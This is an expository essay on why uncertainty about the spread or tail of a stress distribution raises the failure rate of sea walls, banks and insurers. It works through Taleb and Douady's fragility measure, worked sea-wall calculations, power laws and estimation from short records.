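# How uncertainty about the tails of a distribution makes threshold-protected systems more likely to fail

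## The claim and the terms it uses

Many systems that must not fail depend on a threshold. Engineers build a sea wall to a certain height and a bridge to bear a certain load, and a bank holds enough capital to absorb a loss of a certain size. Stress up to that level does little harm, but stress beyond it may make the system fail outright. Nobody can afford to build against every conceivable stress, so somebody has to choose the level. The usual method is to start with a probability distribution for the stress, which gives the probability that the stress falls in any given range, and pick a level that the stress should rarely exceed.

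Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former option trader who writes about probability, and the mathematician Raphael Douady argued in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (2012) that this method leaves a weakness. Their examples are a building, a bridge, a nuclear plant, an airplane and a bank balance sheet, each of which can take stress up to some level and may collapse beyond it. They wrote that such systems are "particularly fragile to uncertainty about the distribution of the stressor", because this uncertainty makes stress more likely to exceed that level.

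According to Taleb and Douady, an engineer's uncertainty about the violence of storms raises the chance of failure even when the estimate is unbiased. The engineer may be as likely to have overestimated the storms as to have underestimated them, but the two errors do not cancel. Storms wilder than assumed raise the chance of failure by more than storms milder by the same amount would lower it.

"Robust" here has its engineering sense, able to withstand stress up to the threshold. "Fragile" means harmed by an increase in the spread of the stress, or by an error about that spread. One and the same wall can be both. (In the formal part of their paper Taleb and Douady give "robust" a different meaning, an upper limit on how strongly the losses in the tail respond to spread.)

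The sentence about bridges and banks appears in the paper's introduction, qualified by "typically" and given without proof. The paper's theorems concern a related quantity, the losses past the threshold weighted by their probability. *Working With Convex Responses* (Taleb and West, 2022), a paper on cancer treatment, repeats the sentence almost word for word. In *'Antifragility' as a mathematical idea*, a letter to *Nature* answering a book review by Michael Shermer, Taleb insisted that the link between fragility and sensitivity to disorder is mathematical and does not depend on empirical data. If so, observation cannot refute the link. It can only establish whether a given bridge or bank meets the conditions. Where the conditions are not met, the effect shrinks or even reverses.

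### A sea wall of fixed height

Suppose a town stands behind a sea wall whose top is 3.5 metres above mean sea level. The town floods in any year when the water rises above the wall. (Real walls also fail by erosion or at a weak section, which this example ignores.) The year's highest water level is the *stressor*, the random quantity that can harm the system. The 3.5-metre level is the *threshold*, written K.

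Suppose also that the yearly highs follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 2 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The standard deviation is this distribution's *scale*, the parameter that sets its spread. The top of the wall is a distance k = 1.5 metres above the average, which is three standard deviations. The *exceedance probability*, the probability that the stressor passes the threshold in a given year, is then 0.00135, or about 1 in 740. Increasing the scale by a fifth, to 0.6 metres, raises it to about 1 in 160, which makes a flood more than four times as likely.

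Designers usually start with a probability they can accept and look up the corresponding level, called a *quantile*. In the example, the level that the sea has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding each year is about 3.9 metres. Dutch practice uses the same probability. In *De basispeilen langs de Nederlandse kust*, a study by the Dutch coastal institute RIKZ, the base levels along the coast are the storm-flood heights that the sea has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding each year, or about 1 per cent per century. Nuclear regulators also ask for estimates at this probability, according to *Accounting for Seasonality in Extreme Sea Level Estimation* (2022).

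Until the middle of the twentieth century, the Dutch set the height of a dike at the highest recorded water level plus about half a metre, rather than working from a distribution of flood heights. *The 1953 Great Flood*, a book chapter, describes the disaster that ended this practice. At the Hook of Holland the sea had reached 3.28 metres in 1894, so the rule would have given about 3.8 metres. On 1 February 1953 the water there rose to 3.85 metres. The flood killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands, most of them in Zeeland, further south, where the water rose higher still. A committee dating from 1939 had already abandoned the old rule. It studied the separate causes of a storm flood, calculated how often floods of different heights should occur, and arrived at 4 to 4.05 metres for the Hook in the year 2000. In a speech printed in the 1962 report of the Delta Committee, which planned the new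 defences, the minister recalled that this figure had met with reservations "from several sides".

### Why the tails are hard to see

The *tails* of a distribution are its far ends, where the extreme values lie. In a *thin-tailed* distribution such as the normal, the probability of extreme values falls very fast. The probability of exceeding the mean by four standard deviations is about 700 times smaller than that of exceeding it by two. In a *fat-tailed* distribution the probability falls slowly. The standard example is a power law, where doubling the distance always divides the probability of exceeding it by the same factor, which is eight if the exponent is 3. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb 2008) illustrates the difference with a sample of a thousand people. Adding the heaviest person on the planet barely changes their total weight, but adding Bill Gates multiplies their total wealth by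 more than 100,000.

A useful threshold lies in the tail of the distribution, where observations are scarce. The Delta Committee had a century of storm-flood levels for the Hook, 1859 to 1958, and needed levels with an exceedance probability of 1 in 10,000 a year. A flood that rare has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a century of records. A record with no overtopping flood is also weak evidence of how likely one is. If the true chance of overtopping the wall in the example is 1 in 740 a year, 87 per cent of century-long records will contain no such flood; if it is 1 in 160, 54 per cent will contain none. Taleb's rule of thumb is that estimating the frequency of an event that comes once in 1,000 days takes perhaps 3,000 days of data, and that an event that comes every 5,000 days takes 15,000 or more.

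Engineers therefore extrapolate by fitting a distribution to the ordinary years, which are plentiful, and following its curve to heights nobody has measured. Many distributions fit the same ordinary years about equally well but give different probabilities for those greater heights. Taleb (2008), in *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant*, observes that assuming a distribution fills the gap in the data but introduces model error.

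Two kinds of uncertainty matter here, and they call for different treatment. Suppose the engineer knows that the yearly highs follow a normal distribution and is unsure only of its exact standard deviation. This is *parameter uncertainty*, in which we know the family of distributions but not the values of its parameters. The standard remedy is to average over the plausible values. For instance, *Allowances for evolving coastal flood risk under uncertain local sea-level rise* (2015) estimated the shape and scale of the flood-height distribution at American tide gauges, drew 1,000 plausible pairs of values for those two parameters, and computed the expected number of floods above each height across all the pairs.

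*Model error* is a wider term that covers any difference between the assumed distribution and the true one, including cases where the yearly highs were never normal or the sea has changed since the records began. Averaging over the parameters of a wrong family of distributions does not correct the choice of family. *Evidence for increasing frequency of extreme coastal sea levels* (2020) shows how much the choice of model can matter. The researchers fitted 13 models to each tide gauge's record, one with constant flood statistics and twelve in which those statistics drift with time, temperature, sea level or an index of North Atlantic air pressure. For Boston, the projected 50-year storm tide (the level with a 1 in 50 chance in any year) was roughly 3.1 metres by 2050, with 4.37 metres between the lowest and highest projections. The researchers warn against treating that range as the proper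 measure of uncertainty, since a single extreme model can stretch it. Still, accounting for parameter uncertainty within any one of the models would not have revealed the disagreement between them.

Taleb and Douady call it "a very generous assumption" that one has the right model and is uncertain only about its parameters. Their technique still works mostly by varying parameters, and they concede that it cannot detect errors caused by omitting an important variable.

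### Averages of curved functions

Errors of opposite sign do not cancel when they pass through a curved function. A function is *convex* if its graph bends upward like a bowl, so that each equal step to the right raises it by more than the last. It is *concave* if it bends the other way. *Antifragility* (Taleb, 2011) uses the squares of die rolls as an example of convexity. The average roll is 3.5, and its square is 12.25, but the average of the squared rolls is (1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25 + 36)/6, or about 15.17.

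This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. The average of a convex function's values is at least as large as the function of the average. For a concave function it is at most as large, and for a straight line the two are equal. The size of the gap depends on how sharply the function curves and how widely the inputs are spread. A die that landed only on 3 or 4 would have the same average roll, 3.5, but its average square would be 12.5, barely above 3.5 squared, which is 12.25.

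Harm usually grows faster than the size of the shock that causes it. In a talk at Stanford, *How Things Gain from Disorder* (2013), Taleb gives the example that a person who jumps ten metres once will die, while a person who jumps one metre ten times will be fine. Taleb and Douady argue that anything still intact must respond in this way. The earth has some 8,000 tiny earthquakes a day, and if damage were proportional to the size of the shock, these would already have brought the houses down. The response curve is convex if damage is counted as a positive number and concave if it is counted as a loss, as it is in their paper.

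The wall's exceedance probability also follows a curve as the scale changes. Milder storms can lower it only to zero, while wilder ones can raise it much further, and the 2012 claim depends on this asymmetry. The extreme case is an event whose estimated probability is zero. Taleb (2012), in *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past*, points out that this estimate must have some error, which can only be upward because probabilities cannot be negative, so the average over the possibilities is above zero.

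### From option trading to tea cups

An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. A put option is the right to sell. It pays only if the market falls below the fixed price, and the further the fall, the more it pays. The seller collects a small fee in ordinary times and pays out heavily in a crash. If the market becomes more volatile, the put becomes more valuable, because deep falls become more likely while the holder still cannot lose more than the fee. Traders call the sensitivity of an option's price to volatility its *vega*.

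A town behind a wall is much like the seller of the put, because nothing happens in most years but the loss is heavy when the water passes K. Taleb and Douady made the parallel exact by defining fragility as a vega, the rate at which the probability-weighted losses beyond K grow as the spread of the distribution grows. Taleb told a Stanford audience that fragile things are those harmed by volatility.

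The argument developed over about four years. The 2008 essay on the limits of statistics, written as banks were failing, was about rare events and the errors in estimating them. In 2009 the *International Journal of Forecasting* published a more technical version of some of the same ideas. Taleb coined "antifragile" in 2011 for things that benefit from variability. The book *Antifragile* and the paper with Douady both date from 2012, and the paper appeared in *Quantitative Finance* in 2013.

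### How often, and how badly

The 2012 sentence is about how far uncertainty about the distribution raises the probability of failure. It leaves open how severe the failure is. A sea that tops the wall by five centimetres for an hour wets some cellars, and one that tops it by a metre may drown people, yet both count as a single exceedance. Some measures are designed to cover only frequency, such as Value-at-Risk, the loss that a bank should exceed only with a stated small probability.

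Taleb and Douady note that two distributions can give the same probability of crossing K but differ greatly in the harm the break causes, so their measure has two parts. For the sea wall, the first is the exceedance probability multiplied by k, the distance from the centre to the top of the wall. The second is the average overshoot, the height of the water above the wall, with years without a flood counted as zero. When the scale rises from 0.5 to 0.6 metres, the exceedance probability grows by a factor of 4.6 and the average overshoot by a factor of 6.3. The overshoot grows more because floods become deeper as well as more frequent, averaging about 19 centimetres over the wall instead of 14.

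How far an event goes past the threshold matters far more when the tails are fat. Taleb reported in the 2008 essay that market losses worse than 5 units averaged around 8, and that moves beyond 50 averaged around 80, so crossing a threshold gives little idea of where the loss will stop. According to the Expertise Network for Flood Protection, Dutch standards for levees, dams and dunes have explicitly accounted for the possible consequences of a flood as well as its probability since January 2017.

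## How doubt about the spread of stress raises the chance of failure

The top of the sea wall is 1.5 metres above the average yearly high. If the standard deviation of the yearly highs is 0.5 metres, the sea passes the top in about 1 year in 740. If the engineer instead doesn't know the standard deviation and thinks it equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6 metres, the average is still 0.5, so the estimate is unbiased. The chance of a flood is about 1 in 11,300 a year at 0.4 metres and about 1 in 160 at 0.6. The average of these two probabilities is about 1 in 318, or 2.3 times the chance when the standard deviation is known to be 0.5.

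Any particular wall faces either the calm sea or the rough one. The 1 in 318 is the best probability for an engineer who cannot tell which, and it is also a frequency across many walls. Suppose a thousand towns build this wall, all assuming a spread of 0.5 metres, but half face a sea with a spread of 0.4 and half a sea with 0.6. The engineers would expect 1.35 floods a year across all the towns, but there will be 3.15 on average, of which 3.1 fall on the towns with the rougher sea. This average over the errors in the estimates is the *expected failure frequency*, as opposed to the *nominal failure probability* that the designers aimed at.

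### Where the curve bends

Write s for the standard deviation and k for the distance from the mean up to the threshold. For a normal stressor the exceedance probability is

P = 1 − Φ(k/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable falls below a point z standard deviations above its mean. As s grows from zero, P follows an S-shaped curve. It stays close to zero while the threshold is many standard deviations away, then climbs, and finally levels off, because a normal stressor can never pass a threshold above its mean more than half the time. The curve is convex on the way up and concave as it levels off.

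The slope of P with respect to s is (k/s²)φ(k/s), where φ(z) = exp(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the bell curve. Differentiating again gives

(k/s³) φ(k/s) (k²/s² − 2).

Everything before the last bracket is positive, so the expression is positive when the bracket is, which happens when k is more than √2 (about 1.41) times s. By Jensen's inequality, doubt about s that leaves its average unchanged then raises the failure probability. When k is smaller than this, such doubt lowers it. The table compares s = 1 with an even chance that s is 0.8 or 1.2.

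| Threshold k | Failure probability, s = 1 | Failure probability, s = 0.8 or 1.2 | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6.3 | 1 in 6.5 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 37 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 318 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 4,660 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 129,000 | 27 |

The reversal at k = 1 is small, so a storm drain that overflows one month in six is about as likely to overflow whether or not the engineer knows the exact spread of the rainfall. The systems that Taleb and Douady had in mind are much lower in the table, where the same 20 per cent doubt about the spread makes failure several times more likely.

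For small doubts, the increase grows with the square of the doubt. Halving the doubt, so that s is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1, cuts the increase in probability at k = 3 from 133 per cent to 34 per cent, about a quarter of its size.

When the threshold is distant, a small chance of a large error in s raises the failure probability far more than a large chance of a moderate error, even if the standard deviation of s is the same. Suppose s has a 90% chance of being 0.933 and a 10% chance of being 1.6. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.2, the same as when s is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. At k = 3 the failure probability is 2.7 times the nominal one, slightly more than in the equal-chance case. At k = 5 it is 310 times the nominal one, compared with 27 times in the equal-chance case.

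Taleb's textbook *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes the same point with kurtosis, a measure of how much of a distribution's variance comes from its extreme values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If its variance is equally likely to take either of two values, the kurtosis can rise to 6 at most. If the variance instead has one chance in a thousand of being a thousand times its average, the kurtosis can reach about 3,000.

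The crossover is at 1.41 standard deviations if the average of s is held fixed, and at √3, or about 1.73, if the average variance, s², is held fixed. Fixing the average variance also makes the effect slightly smaller. With a variance of 0.64 or 1.36, whose average is 1, doubt multiplies the chance of failure at k = 3 by 1.9 instead of 2.3. For thresholds between 1.41 and 1.73 standard deviations, the choice of which average to fix determines whether doubt raises or lowers the chance of failure. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* mentions a long debate over this choice and concludes that it matters little so long as one is consistent, which is fair for distant thresholds.

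The same book uses the height of the curve at each point, rather than the area beyond it, to separate the body, shoulders and tails. When s becomes uncertain, a normal curve rises within 0.66 standard deviations of the mean, falls between there and about 2.1, and rises again further out. The book defines the tail as this outermost region, where the curve's height is convex to errors in the scale.

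These crossovers are consistent with the 1.41. The area beyond a threshold at 1.8 standard deviations includes a strip of the shoulder, which loses probability, and the whole tail, which gains more than the strip loses. Taleb and Douady call the difference between the averaged tail and the tail at the average parameter the "missed fragility". They observe that if the curve rises at every point beyond K, the area beyond K must rise too. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and for a normal stressor the area also rises at thresholds well below those that meet it.

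Jeff Holman's review of *Antifragile* treated the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, as a bet on rare events. In his reply, *Four Points Beginner Risk Managers Should Learn from Jeff Holman's Mistakes*, Taleb (2014) applied the reversal to the index. He said that the VIX depends mostly on options whose fixed price is close to the current market price, and that these lose value when the tails get fatter, because fatter tails with the same variance make ordinary days quieter. In the normal case, such an option's value is proportional to s, and doubt that keeps the average variance fixed lowers the average s.

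Unlike doubt about the spread, doubt about the mean raises P at every threshold above the mean, because P is convex in the mean there, but the effect is weaker. If the mean is equally likely to be 0.2 standard deviations above or below its estimate, P is multiplied by 1.2 at k = 3 and by about 1.6 at k = 5.

### Power laws

If stress follows a power law with scale (minimum) m and exponent α, the probability that it exceeds a threshold x is (m/x)^α. Suppose the exponent is 3 and the scale is equally likely to be 20 per cent lower or 20 per cent higher than m. The probability of exceeding x is then multiplied by (0.8³ + 1.2³)/2 = 1.12. Because the scale enters the formula only as the factor m^α, this multiple does not depend on x and is the same at ten times the minimum as at a million times.

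For both the normal distribution and the power law, the exceedance probability is convex in the scale wherever the density (the height of the curve) falls faster than the inverse square of the distance from the centre, or from zero for a power law. This holds when a change of scale stretches the distribution about that same point. For a normal stressor, the density falls this fast beyond 1.41 standard deviations, and the fall gets steeper further out, which is why the multiples in the table grow so quickly. A power law's density falls as a fixed power of the distance, so the effect of doubt about the scale has the same direction at any distance. The doubt raises the probability if the exponent is above 1, has no effect if it is exactly 1, and lowers the probability slightly if it is below 1.

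A stressor spread evenly up to some physical maximum is another exception to the rule. If the engineer is unsure of the maximum but knows that it lies above the threshold, averaging the failure probability over the possible maxima gives a lower result than calculating it from the average maximum. If some possible maxima lie below the threshold and others above, averaging can give a positive failure probability where the average maximum would give zero.

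With power laws, though, people are usually less sure of the exponent than of the scale, and doubt about the exponent has a larger effect. Suppose the exponent is equally likely to be 2.5 or 3.5 instead of a known 3. At a threshold 10 times the minimum, the nominal probability is 1 in 1,000, and doubt multiplies it by 1.74. The multiplier rises to 5.05 at 100 times the minimum and about 16 at 1,000 times. Doubt raises the probability at every threshold above the minimum, because (m/x)^α is convex in α there.

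Taleb (2016), in *Stochastic Tail Exponent For Asymmetric Power Laws*, proved that doubt about the exponent that leaves its average unchanged raises the mean of the variable and, in the far tail, the average size of events beyond a threshold. The mean rises because it equals m·α/(α − 1), which is convex in α. The effect is larger when the exponent is closer to 1. Replacing an exponent of 3 with an even chance of 2.5 or 3.5 raises the mean by only 2 per cent, although it multiplies the probability of exceeding the hundredfold threshold by five. Replacing an exponent of 1.5 with an even chance of 1.2 or 1.8 raises the mean by 37.5 per cent.

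Taleb applied the argument to deaths in war, where the fitted tail exponent is around one half and a cap on casualties keeps the mean finite. Historical casualty figures are unreliable, and Taleb argued that this makes the true average more likely to be above the estimate than below it.

### Ratios and amounts

Doubt about scale multiplies the exceedance probability by more when tails are thin. A normal stressor has a probability of about 8 in 10²⁴ of exceeding ten standard deviations, and 20 per cent doubt about s multiplies this by 2.6 million, to 2 in 10¹⁷. For a power law with exponent 3, a threshold at ten times the minimum is also nearly ten standard deviations above the mean. The same doubt about scale raises the probability of exceeding it from 0.00100 to 0.00112. That is a rise of only 12 per cent, but the absolute increase of 0.00012 is trillions of times larger than the normal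 stressor's.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, put this in terms of ruin, meaning irrecoverable harm. They argued that the more one distrusts a model, the more uncertain the tails are and the more cautious one should be. But they limited the point to fat tails. With thin tails, they wrote, more uncertainty might raise the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰, which is "not quite worrisome". For a normal distribution, a 16 per cent increase in the standard deviation is enough to do this. With fat tails, the effect matters because the probability of ruin is already substantial.

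Their comparison holds the distance fixed, but a designer usually fixes the probability instead. That reverses the result, and doubt raises the failure rate of the thin-tailed design more, both as a ratio and in absolute terms. Suppose two engineers each build to a nominal failure probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, one assuming a normal stressor and the other a power law with exponent 3. With 20 per cent doubt about scale, the normal design fails about 1 year in 2,060 and the power-law design about 1 year in 8,900. Even doubt of half a point about the exponent raises the power-law design's failure rate only to 1 in 4,100.

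An engineer who assumes a normal curve would conclude that a low wall is enough. Under the normal curve, the stress exceeded with probability 1 in 10,000 is 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, while under the power law it is 21.5 times the minimum, or 23 standard deviations above the mean. The figure of 10⁻⁴⁰ is also reassuring only if we are sure that the tail is thin, since even a tiny chance of a fatter tail would raise the probability of failure far above it.

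### Taleb and Douady's measure

In their formal definition of fragility, Taleb and Douady count low outcomes as harmful, so their K lies below Ω, the centre of the distribution. For a sea wall, high outcomes are harmful, so K lies above Ω, but the definition works in the same way.

Two averages go into the definition. The *lower semi-deviation*, s⁻, is the average distance of outcomes from the centre on the harmful side, counting outcomes on the good side as zero. The *tail integral*, written ξ, is the same average restricted to outcomes beyond K, with everything short of K also counting as zero. Taleb and Douady chose distances rather than squared distances so that the measure would exist for very fat tails, where the variance can be infinite. The fragility at K is then

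V = the change in ξ divided by the change in s⁻,

for a small change in the spread. Taleb and Douady call a system that suffers from this variability beyond K "K-fragile". Taleb and West repeat the definition ten years later and add that fragility in the tail maps to a risk of financial ruin, while fragility elsewhere need not.

If K is at the centre, ξ and s⁻ are the same thing and V is 1. Moving K outwards makes V depart from 1, and for a normal stressor the path has a simple formula. There s⁻ is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s, and ξ is s⁻ multiplied by exp(−z²/2), with z = k/s. Differentiating both with respect to s and dividing gives

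V = (1 + z²) exp(−z²/2).

V rises to a peak of 1.21 at one standard deviation, then falls back to 1 at z = 1.585, which Taleb and Douady report as the boundary for a normal distribution. Their theorem about curved responses, covered in a later section, applies to thresholds beyond that point. V drops to 0.11 at three standard deviations and 0.0001 at five.

Taleb and Douady call a distribution *b-robust* beyond K if V is at most b at K and at every more distant level. By this definition, a wall at five standard deviations is about a thousand times more robust than a wall at three. But V measures an absolute change, the extra tail for each extra unit of spread. Dividing that change by the original tail gives the relative sensitivity, which for the normal case is exactly 1 + z². A 1 per cent error in s therefore changes the tail integral by about 10 per cent at three standard deviations and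 about 26 per cent at five. Moving the threshold outwards makes a system more robust in the formal sense but makes its nominal figure less trustworthy.

The table shows how different the two readings can be when the tails are fat. It compares a normal distribution to a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation. The t distribution is also bell-shaped, but its tails follow a power law with exponent 3.

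| Threshold, in standard deviations | V, normal | Relative sensitivity, normal | V, Student's t | Relative sensitivity, Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 5 | 0.52 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 10 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 26 | 0.11 | 2.9 |

A wall five standard deviations out is over a thousand times more fragile by V under a fat-tailed stressor than under a normal one, but about nine times less sensitive in relative terms. The 2012 paper's claim is therefore true of the ratio between actual and nominal risk for a wall far out on a normal tail, although such a wall has very little fragility by the paper's own measure, V.

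A regulator who has licensed a plant at one failure in a million years cares about the ratio, because it shows how far off the licensed rate could be, while an insurer covering the damage cares about the amount.

Taleb and Douady also define grades of robustness for the far tail, based on whether V stays bounded when multiplied by a growing function of distance. The normal distribution passes this test with any exponential function. Student's t fails with every exponential function but passes the weaker test with a suitable power. These grades distinguish thin tails from fat ones better than a single value of b does.

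They also rejected the average outcome among failures, which many risk managers use, because its sensitivity to the spread is a poor guide to fragility. When the standard deviation at the sea wall increases from 0.5 to 0.6 metres, the average flood level, measured from the mean yearly high, rises by only 3 per cent.

The tail integral becomes convex in the spread when the threshold is more than one standard deviation from the mean, while the probability becomes convex only beyond 1.41 standard deviations. Taleb and Douady call the integral's second derivative with respect to the spread "second-order fragility", and it determines the bias when the spread is uncertain.

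All this assumes that the engineer computes V from a distribution close enough to the true one. Taleb and Douady warn of "paradoxical effects" when it is not. As s⁻ rises, the tail might fatten for a while and then draw back, so that the real fragility is lower than the measured one. The reverse can also happen, and then the measure dangerously understates the fragility. They say that any one of three conditions will typically prevent this:

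- The assumed and the true distribution both have a single peak, and their percentiles move together.
- The true distribution is wider than the assumed one at every percentile, or narrower at every percentile.
- V moves in only one direction as s⁻ varies over the whole range where its true value might lie.

A normal stressor with a known mean and an unknown standard deviation always meets the second condition. It meets the third only while the threshold is at least one standard deviation from the mean, since V falls again once s exceeds k. At the sea wall, the third condition would fail only if the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 metres, three times the assumed value. The conditions are harder to check in the cases that matter most, because a record of ordinary years can show that the middle of a distribution has widened but gives little evidence that the far percentiles have moved the same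 way.

### Doubt without a parameter

The calculations so far have treated only one number as uncertain, either a standard deviation or an exponent. Recent work on estimating rare events covers a broader case, in which the true distribution may be anything within a certain distance of the assumed one.

Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, start from a normal distribution and consider the highest probability of the rare event among all distributions within a Wasserstein distance δ of it. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. They prove that as the threshold r moves outwards, this worst-case probability falls no faster than about δ²/r². Doubling the distance to the threshold therefore divides this lower bound by four, whereas the normal probability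 falls much faster.

Moving a fraction δ²/r² of the probability from the centre to the threshold, a distance r away, uses up exactly the allowance. For a threshold five standard deviations away and a δ of one hundredth of a standard deviation, the nominal probability of failure is 1 in 3.5 million, while the worst-case formula gives about 1 in 11,000. This can happen without any individual parameter being noticeably wrong.

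These are worst cases, whereas the multiples in the earlier table are averages over errors that an engineer thinks plausible. The worst distribution in the ball may put a small amount of probability right at the threshold, but nothing about storms would concentrate stress there.

Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, examined how much distributionally robust methods inflate risk measures such as expected shortfall, the average loss beyond a stated quantile. With Wasserstein distances, the inflation gets worse as the assumed tail gets thinner. The worst-case loss grows roughly like the nominal loss raised to a fixed power if the assumed tail is a power law, but faster than any fixed power if the tail is thinner than any power law.

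Deo also studied a family of distances that compare the probabilities two distributions give to the same event, ignoring how far apart the outcomes are. With these distances the order can reverse, so that the chance of failure is inflated by a power for fat tails, while the guaranteed inflation for thin tails is only a constant factor. Whether thin or fat tails are more sensitive to doubt therefore depends on the kind of doubt.

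Deo's remedy is to fit the tail at a level where data are still adequate, extrapolate from there, and exclude any distribution with a fatter tail than the extrapolated one. The resulting worst case grows at the same rate as the true risk. In tests on Danish fire-insurance losses and stock-market data, this approach avoided the severely inflated estimates that the usual methods produce. The protection depends on the extrapolated tail being right, which is in doubt for a flood wall with a century of records.

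Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, found that ignorance about the far tail causes much larger errors when the inputs have fat tails. They studied the probability that the total of many independent inputs, such as an insurer's claims over a year, passes a high level. To imitate a modeller who has never seen the extremes, they cut off each input's distribution at the value it exceeds one time in a thousand. The true probability was about 1 in 100,000, and the truncated model missed almost all of it when the inputs followed Student's t with 2.5 or 4 degrees of freedom. The errors shrank as the tails got thinner and were much smaller for normal inputs.

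They explain the difference by how a large total comes about. With thin tails, many inputs each run a little high at once, and the ordinary range of the data is enough to calculate how likely that is. With fat tails, a single enormous input is usually responsible, and cutting off the tail removes that input from the model. Fat-tailed inputs also require more data. In one of their experiments, with ten inputs, estimates from a million observations of a fat-tailed input were about as good as estimates from a thousand observations of a thin-tailed one.

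Their result is compatible with the large multiples for normal stressors because the modeller in their experiment makes a different mistake. An engineer who is unsure of s knows that the bell curve continues beyond the recorded data and doubts only how wide it is. A modeller who relies on the recorded data alone in effect assigns zero probability to anything larger than the largest recorded value. That error always understates the danger, and it leaves out more of the danger when the tail is fatter.

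## Thresholds set from short records

The examples so far used a round figure of 20 per cent for the uncertainty about the spread. In practice, this uncertainty depends largely on the number of past observations. Gerrard and Tsanakas (2010), in *Failure Probability Under Parameter Uncertainty*, worked out how much a short record raises the failure rate. Their main example is an insurance company, which fails if its losses in a year exceed its capital. The European Solvency II rules allow a 0.5 per cent chance of this each year. Flood defences and stocks of antiviral drugs also fail when the water level or the demand exceeds a set limit.

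The company fits a distribution to its n past losses and sets its capital at the level that, under the fitted distribution, the next loss has a 0.5 per cent chance of exceeding. A different run of years would have led it to hold a different amount, so the threshold is random, as is the next loss. The expected failure frequency is the probability that the next loss exceeds the threshold when both are treated as random. Gerrard and Tsanakas consider a regulator who oversees many independent companies that all use this method. Some hold too much capital and some too little, depending on which losses their records happen to contain.

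### The exponential case

The calculation is simplest when losses follow an exponential distribution, in which the probability of a loss above x is exp(−x/θ), where θ is the average loss. If p is the confidence level, the nominal failure probability is 1 − p.

A company that knew θ would hold θ ln(1/(1−p)), which is 4.6 times the average loss for a nominal 1 per cent. It doesn't know θ, so it uses the average of its n past losses, θ̂, and holds θ̂ ln(1/(1−p)). Its true probability of failure is then

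(1−p)^(θ̂/θ).

If the past losses happened to average exactly θ, the true probability of exceeding the threshold equals the nominal one. If they averaged 20 per cent below θ, a nominal 1 per cent is really 2.5 per cent, and if they averaged 20 per cent above it, 0.4 per cent. The average of those two is 1.45 per cent, which is higher than the nominal 1 per cent.

The last step is to average over every record the company might have had. The ratio θ̂/θ is the mean of n independent exponential variables, each with an average of 1. For one such variable E, the average of exp(−tE) is 1/(1+t). Setting t = ln(1/(1−p))/n and multiplying n of these factors together gives

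expected failure frequency = [1 + (1/n) ln(1/(1−p))]^(−n).

The frequency does not depend on θ, so the regulator can calculate it without knowing any company's true average loss. With ten past losses, a nominal frequency of 1 per cent becomes 2.26 per cent, 0.5 per cent becomes 1.42 per cent, and 0.1 per cent becomes 0.52 per cent. Fifty-four per cent of the companies hold too little capital.

The ratio of actual to nominal failures rises as the target gets stricter, and is 2.3, 2.8 and 5.2 in these three cases. For long records, it is roughly exp(L²/2n), where L = ln(1/(1−p)). A century of exponential data is ample for a 1-in-100 threshold, which then fails 1.11 per cent of the time. For a 1-in-10,000 threshold, like the one the Dutch use for their coast, the same century of data gives a failure rate of about 1 in 6,700.

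The earlier 20 per cent doubt corresponds to a record of 25 exponential losses, because the average of n such losses has a typical relative error of 1/√n. With only ten losses, the doubt is 32 per cent. For the standard deviation of a normal stressor, about 13 observations reduce the doubt to 20 per cent.

### More unknowns, more failures

When a stressor is normal, its mean and standard deviation σ must both be estimated from the n observations in the record. The threshold is the estimated mean plus z estimated standard deviations, where z is 2.33 for a nominal 1 per cent. The distance from the estimated mean to the next stress has variance σ²(1 + 1/n), where σ² comes from the stress itself and σ²/n from the error in the mean. Because the estimated standard deviation is also random, dividing the distance by it gives, after scaling, a Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.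 The expected failure frequency is the probability that a variable with this t distribution exceeds z√((n−1)/(n+1)).

Gerrard and Tsanakas also studied the Weibull distribution, which insurers use because its shape can vary. It has no such formula, so they simulated ten million loss histories for each record length. They compared two ways of estimating the parameters. Maximum likelihood picks the values that make the recorded losses most probable. Probability-weighted moments uses averages in which each loss is weighted according to its rank. The table gives the expected failure frequency when the nominal frequency is 1 per cent.

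| Past observations | Exponential or Pareto | Normal, mean known | Normal or lognormal | Weibull, weighted moments | Weibull, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.26% | 2.12% | 3.23% | 3.06% | 5.31% |
| 20 | 1.59% | 1.53% | 1.97% | 1.99% | 2.37% |
| 50 | 1.22% | 1.20% | 1.35% | 1.39% | 1.46% |
| 100 | 1.11% | 1.10% | 1.17% | 1.20% | 1.24% |

A normal distribution with a known mean has one unknown parameter, as the exponential does, and thresholds estimated for the two fail about as often. With ten observations, having to estimate the mean as well raises the failure frequency by half.

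The estimation method matters most for very short records. With ten recorded losses and a target failure probability of 0.1 per cent, a threshold set from a Weibull distribution fitted by maximum likelihood fails 3.24 per cent of the time, 32 times the target. Fitting by weighted moments reduces this to 1.29 per cent. With 50 losses the two methods differ little. Neither method removes the excess risk of failure, because both produce a single best estimate, which is then used as if it were exact.

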